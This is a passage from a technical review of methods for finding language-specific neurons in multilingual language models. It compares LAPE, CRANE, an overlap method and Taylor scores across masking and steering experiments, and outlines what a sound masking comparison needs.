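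Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ)·Rⱼ.

Each input receives a share of each output's relevance in proportion to its contribution to that output. In the earlier two-neuron network, z = h₁ − 2·h₂ = 1, with contributions of 2 and −1. If z starts with a relevance of 1, the neurons receive 2 and −1. These equal g·h if g is the gradient of z instead of the loss.

The match extends through any number of layers in a ReLU network without added constants, because a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. It doesn't hold for smooth activation functions. Relevance propagation usually passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, which amounts to using the ratio of the function's output to its input where backpropagation uses the slope. For SiLU at an input of 1, the ratio is 0.73 and the slope is 0.93. In a gated block, relevance propagation has to divide the relevance between the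 gate and its linear partner to keep the total constant, whereas g·h gives the full amount to each. Le and Li use AttnLRP, an extension with its own rules for transformers, so CRANE's relevance is related to g·h but not equal to it.

CRANE does not rank neurons by relevance directly. It adds up a neuron's relevance over the tokens of each text and then calculates the kurtosis of these totals over many texts:

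kurtosis = mean of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts give values far from the rest. CRANE rescales it within each layer and selects neurons whose value is high for one language compared with the others.

Le and Li expect neurons necessary for a language to have this kind of distribution, but kurtosis doesn't measure how large the relevance is. A neuron with a relevance of 1.0 on half the Vietnamese texts and 0.8 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. A neuron with a relevance of 0.01 on one text in a hundred and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. CRANE would rank the second neuron higher, although the first contributes far more to Vietnamese.

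### How the rankings can disagree

The table gives values for three invented neurons in French and German. Neuron P fires on 90 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of German ones. Neurons Q and R fire on every token. When a neuron fires, its activation stays close to the value in the table, and each output vector has length 1. Where the table gives two values, the first is for French and the second for German.

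| Neuron | h | g | LAPE | Overlap | PLND importance | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 0 | −0.001, −0.001 | 0.10 | about 0.1 | 2, 0 | 0.002, 0 |
| Q | 1, 1 | −0.2, −0.001 | 0.69 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.001 |
| R | 2, 0.5 | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.69 | about 0 | 2, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.05 |

All three methods that ignore the gradient classify neuron P as a French neuron, but to first order, zeroing it would barely change the loss. Neuron Q is equally active in both languages, and only the Taylor score shows that the model depends on it for French. This could happen if later layers use Q's vector to choose French word endings and ignore it in German. LAPE misses neuron R because R's activation is always positive and differs between the languages only in size.

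The Taylor score can also miss some language-specific neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation h is near zero on English text and near 0.7 on text in other languages. Later layers may use its inactivity to identify the text as English. But zeroing the neuron on English text changes almost nothing, and g·h is near zero because h is. The general form of the estimate, g·(r − h), can detect such a neuron if r is its average activation on other languages.

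How a method selects neurons across layers also affects the results. Tang and colleagues ranked all the neurons of LLaMA-2-70B together. They found about 23,000 language-specific neurons, with roughly 7,000 in the second layer and only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. *Language Arithmetics* found most of the language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B in layers 17 to 28. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, took the least important tenth of every layer in their translation models, so their method could not have shown that some layers have many more language-specific neurons than others.

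### Masking results for LAPE and CRANE

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with three other methods in LLaMA-2-7B, silencing 1 per cent of the neurons or parameters each time. The first selected neurons that fired on more than 95 per cent of a language's tokens, the second applied the entropy formula to average activations instead of firing rates, and the third compared the model's weights before and after training on instructions in one language. Silencing the neurons LAPE selected did the most selective damage. Silencing the Indonesian neurons selected by average activation also harmed the model's Spanish.

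They left out most existing methods that score neurons directly because those methods took too much computation, which is not a problem for the Taylor score.

Zeroing a language's neurons did less selective damage when the model had to write answers. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from LLaMA-2-70B on a scale from 1 to 10. Zeroing French neurons lowered the French rating from 4.19 to 2.50, but zeroing Spanish neurons lowered it almost as much, to 2.57. Zeroing random neurons barely changed it, at 4.22.

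Le and Li say they masked the same number of neurons in LLaMA2-7B with CRANE, LAPE and random selection, but they don't give the number. The table shows percentage accuracy on a different four-option test for each language.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
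| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

The paper's claim that CRANE consistently beats both alternatives fails for Chinese. Masking CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, while masking random neurons lowered it by 3.0. Masking CRANE's English or Vietnamese neurons hurt Chinese far more than masking its Chinese neurons did. We would expect this if the method finds neurons that matter to the model in general but is less reliable at matching them to languages.

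The damage was more selective in the chat version of the model. Masking the Vietnamese neurons found in the original model lowered the chat version's Vietnamese score from 40.7 to 28.7 per cent, but its English score only from 47.2 to 44.3.

### How much more damage per neuron?

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* claims up to 4.9 times more damage per neuron than LAPE, based on tests of Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text. This result depends on replacing each activation with its mean over the other languages. The appendix repeats the test with activations set to zero instead. The table shows how much the loss rose for the language whose neurons the researchers silenced.

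| Language | LAPE neurons | LAPE, zero | LAPE, mean | Overlap neurons | Overlap, zero | Overlap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
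| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Total neurons, average rise | 4,587 | 0.406 | 0.568 | 2,972 | 0.373 | 1.198 |

With mean replacement, ablating the overlap method's neurons did about twice as much damage on average as ablating LAPE's, although the overlap method selected fewer neurons. With zeroing, it did slightly less damage on average than ablating LAPE's. The figure of 4.9 is the ratio of the two methods' damage per neuron under mean replacement, averaged over languages. For zeroing, the ratio is about 2.4.

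In the paper's results for Spanish, replacing neurons' activations with means did eleven times as much damage as replacing them with zeros. This contradicts the paper's account, which describes the two interventions as similar for languages other than English and attributes the difference between them to English neurons that are near zero on English text. Yet the Spanish neurons had an average activation of only −0.01 on other languages, so the two replacements should be nearly the same for a typical neuron. A few neurons with unusual averages may have caused most of the damage, or many small differences may have added up. Ablating the neurons individually would help distinguish these explanations, and would show whether "damage per neuron" is a meaningful average.

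The overlap method was selective. With mean replacement, the loss in the other languages rose by only 0.006 on average. When the researchers made LAPE select the same number of neurons, the overlap method's ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere was still 4 to 8 times higher than LAPE's. Unlike the first result, this comparison included neurons assigned to several languages.

The 989 neurons that both LAPE and the overlap method chose raised the loss by 0.265 in the target language and 0.001 in the others. The 3,598 neurons that only LAPE chose raised it by 0.103 and 0.021, and the 1,983 that only the overlap method chose raised it by 0.295 and 0.004. Agreement between the methods was therefore a good sign of specificity. Selecting neurons with both distinct activations and high Taylor scores might work for the same reason.

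The methods ranked in the same order on task accuracy. On a multiple-choice reading test, the model scored 47.0 per cent with no neurons silenced. Silencing a language's neurons lowered the score in that language by 4.9 points with the overlap method and 2.8 with LAPE. Scores in the other languages hardly changed.

None of these comparisons includes the Taylor score, and the tests described earlier compared Taylor-scored weights and attention heads only with random or low-scoring ones. It is therefore unknown whether the Taylor score would beat LAPE at finding neurons that only one language needs. CRANE's results are the nearest indirect evidence because its relevance score resembles g·h, but selecting by kurtosis could change the ranking completely.

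### Steering the output language

Most steering experiments, which change activations to make a model write in a chosen language, use neurons found by LAPE.

Tang and colleagues raised the activations of neurons specific to the question's language to their average on text in that language. In LLaMA-2-70B, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40 to 99 per cent for Indonesian and from 60 to 97 per cent for Vietnamese. GPT-4 rated the answers slightly higher than before for Indonesian and slightly lower for Vietnamese.

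*Language Arithmetics* set a harder task, in which a model had to answer in a different language from the question without being told to. The researchers translated six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", into 21 languages. In the main version, they zeroed the neurons for the question's language and increased the activation of each target-language neuron by its average on that language. They compared this with replacing the activation with that average, and with DiffMean, which uses the difference between the average on the target language and the average on the other 20. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for Llama-3.1-8B, using the 5 per cent of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores.

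| Change to the target language's neurons | Question's language left on | Question's language switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Replace with the average | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| DiffMean | 37.5 | 51.2 |

Steering worked best for languages with plenty of training data, such as Chinese and German. An automatic classifier identified the language of each answer, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not thoroughly test whether the answers were fluent. The comparison also lacks a baseline that steers random neurons, although this would be unlikely to produce a particular language.

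With its English neurons switched off, Llama-3.1-8B still used English, but it answered a few English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. With French neurons off as well, the answers that changed language were mostly in Russian.

The overlap method's results suggest why English was hard to switch off. In a test that switched Llama-3.1-8B from English to six other languages, changing LAPE's 61 English neurons produced the intended language only 1 per cent of the time. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports 76 per cent after moving 68 English neurons, whose average activation on English was negative, to their average on other languages. An ordinary Taylor score could easily miss such neurons if their activations are near zero on English text, as they are for most of the English neurons in that study.

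A high Taylor score doesn't guarantee that a neuron is useful for steering. Neuron Q in the invented example matters for French but has the same activation in both languages, so setting it to its French average in a German text would change nothing. The first-order estimate to use for steering is g·d, where d is the planned change to the activation and the loss measures how poorly the model predicts an answer in the target language. We therefore can't infer from LAPE's steering results how well Taylor-ranked neurons would work.

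### Does steering improve performance?

Mondal and colleagues tested whether language-specific neurons could help a model apply a skill learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples of XNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and XQuAD (answering questions about a passage). They then set the activations of the neurons specific to the test language to a fixed value. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 using neurons found with LAPE, as accuracy for XNLI and the percentage of exactly correct answers for XQuAD.

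| Task and language | Unchanged | Mean | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 | 10 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 | 33 |

Setting neurons to their average activation in the test language gave no consistent gain, and it greatly lowered the score on Chinese XQuAD. The 90th-percentile rule selected a largely different set of neurons but gave no consistent gain either, although it raised the Chinese XQuAD score from 56 to 61. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the task also relies on these neurons, and that overwriting their activations destroys what they contribute.

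They also argue that setting a neuron's activation to zero may not switch it off, because doing so raised perplexity but did not greatly reduce task performance. Task performance did not fall much on XNLI, but on XQuAD, zeroing LAPE neurons lowered the Hindi score from 38 to 23, while setting them to their 10th-percentile activation lowered it only to 37.

Training the selected neurons did not help either, and training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. But the researchers also trained the attention layers and the final classifier in every case, and these may have learned the task without much help from the feed-forward neurons. The result still raises a concern about *LANDeRMT*, which reported no comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

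*Language Arithmetics*, using LAPE on the same two models, reports gains of up to 10 to 20 per cent on translation and other tasks, although many effects were small or neutral. The results were more consistent for translation and question answering than for XNLI and multiple-choice reading. The paper attributes its disagreement with Mondal and colleagues partly to adding to activations instead of replacing them, and partly to using models that hadn't been trained on the tasks. Another possible reason is that a model that hasn't been trained on a task sometimes answers in the wrong language, so steering could raise its score by correcting the language without making it better at the task.

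Neither study used Taylor-ranked neurons. They might be even more likely to be needed for a task, since the Taylor score selects neurons for their effect on the loss rather than for a difference in activation. Overwriting them with a language average could therefore do more harm than overwriting LAPE neurons.

### What a sound masking test needs

A direct comparison should test every method with the same number of selected neurons, and repeat this for several numbers. It should also include random neurons as a control. Le and Li matched theirs to the selected set by number and module type, and this comparison showed the weakness of CRANE's Chinese set. The random neurons should also come from the same layers as the selected ones, because a random choice from the whole model would mostly fall in the middle layers, where LAPE finds few language-specific neurons.

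Control neurons should also match the selected neurons in activation size. Otherwise a method could appear to find French neurons by choosing very active ones, whose removal changes the residual stream more. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* has the best existing control, which moves random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations as the selected neurons. Moving the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013 in both the target language and the others, while moving the selected neurons raised it by 1.198 in the target language. However, two standard deviations is a tiny change for a neuron whose activation hardly varies. Matching the length of the change in the residual stream, which is the change in n multiplied by ‖w‖, would be stricter.

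The test should measure damage in every language, including English and close relatives of the target. Tang and colleagues' ratings for French and Spanish show how much a test could miss by leaving out a related language. Using translations of the same sentences keeps the subject matter constant, so the effect of zeroing "French" neurons can't come from topics that are common in French text. It is also better to report both loss and accuracy, because zeroing can raise perplexity while barely changing task accuracy.

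Damage must be measured on different texts from those used to select the neurons, or a method's score will partly reflect how well it fits its own sample. Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on a million tokens per language from Wikipedia pages dated after September 2022, so that the pages could not have been in the models' training data. Tests of the overlap method used separate Wikipedia text and a collection of translated sentences. The translated sentences also help check that the neurons are not specific to the style of an encyclopaedia.

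Each set of neurons should be tested both by setting its activations to zero and by replacing them with their means over the other languages. Testing only with means would disadvantage the Taylor score |g·h|, which estimates the effect of zeroing, but testing only with zeros would miss the English neurons that the overlap method found. The comparison should also include a Taylor ranking based on g·(r − h), where r is the mean over the other languages.

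Finally, the test should silence all the neurons in each selected set together, because single-neuron scores do not add up to the effect of a group. Exact ablation of the highest-ranked neurons one at a time would show how much of the joint effect comes from a few of them. With seven languages, two replacement values and five methods (the two Taylor rankings, LAPE, the overlap method and matched random neurons), the joint test needs 70 interventions. Each requires only forward passes over the test texts, so the comparison is feasible for an 8-billion-parameter model.
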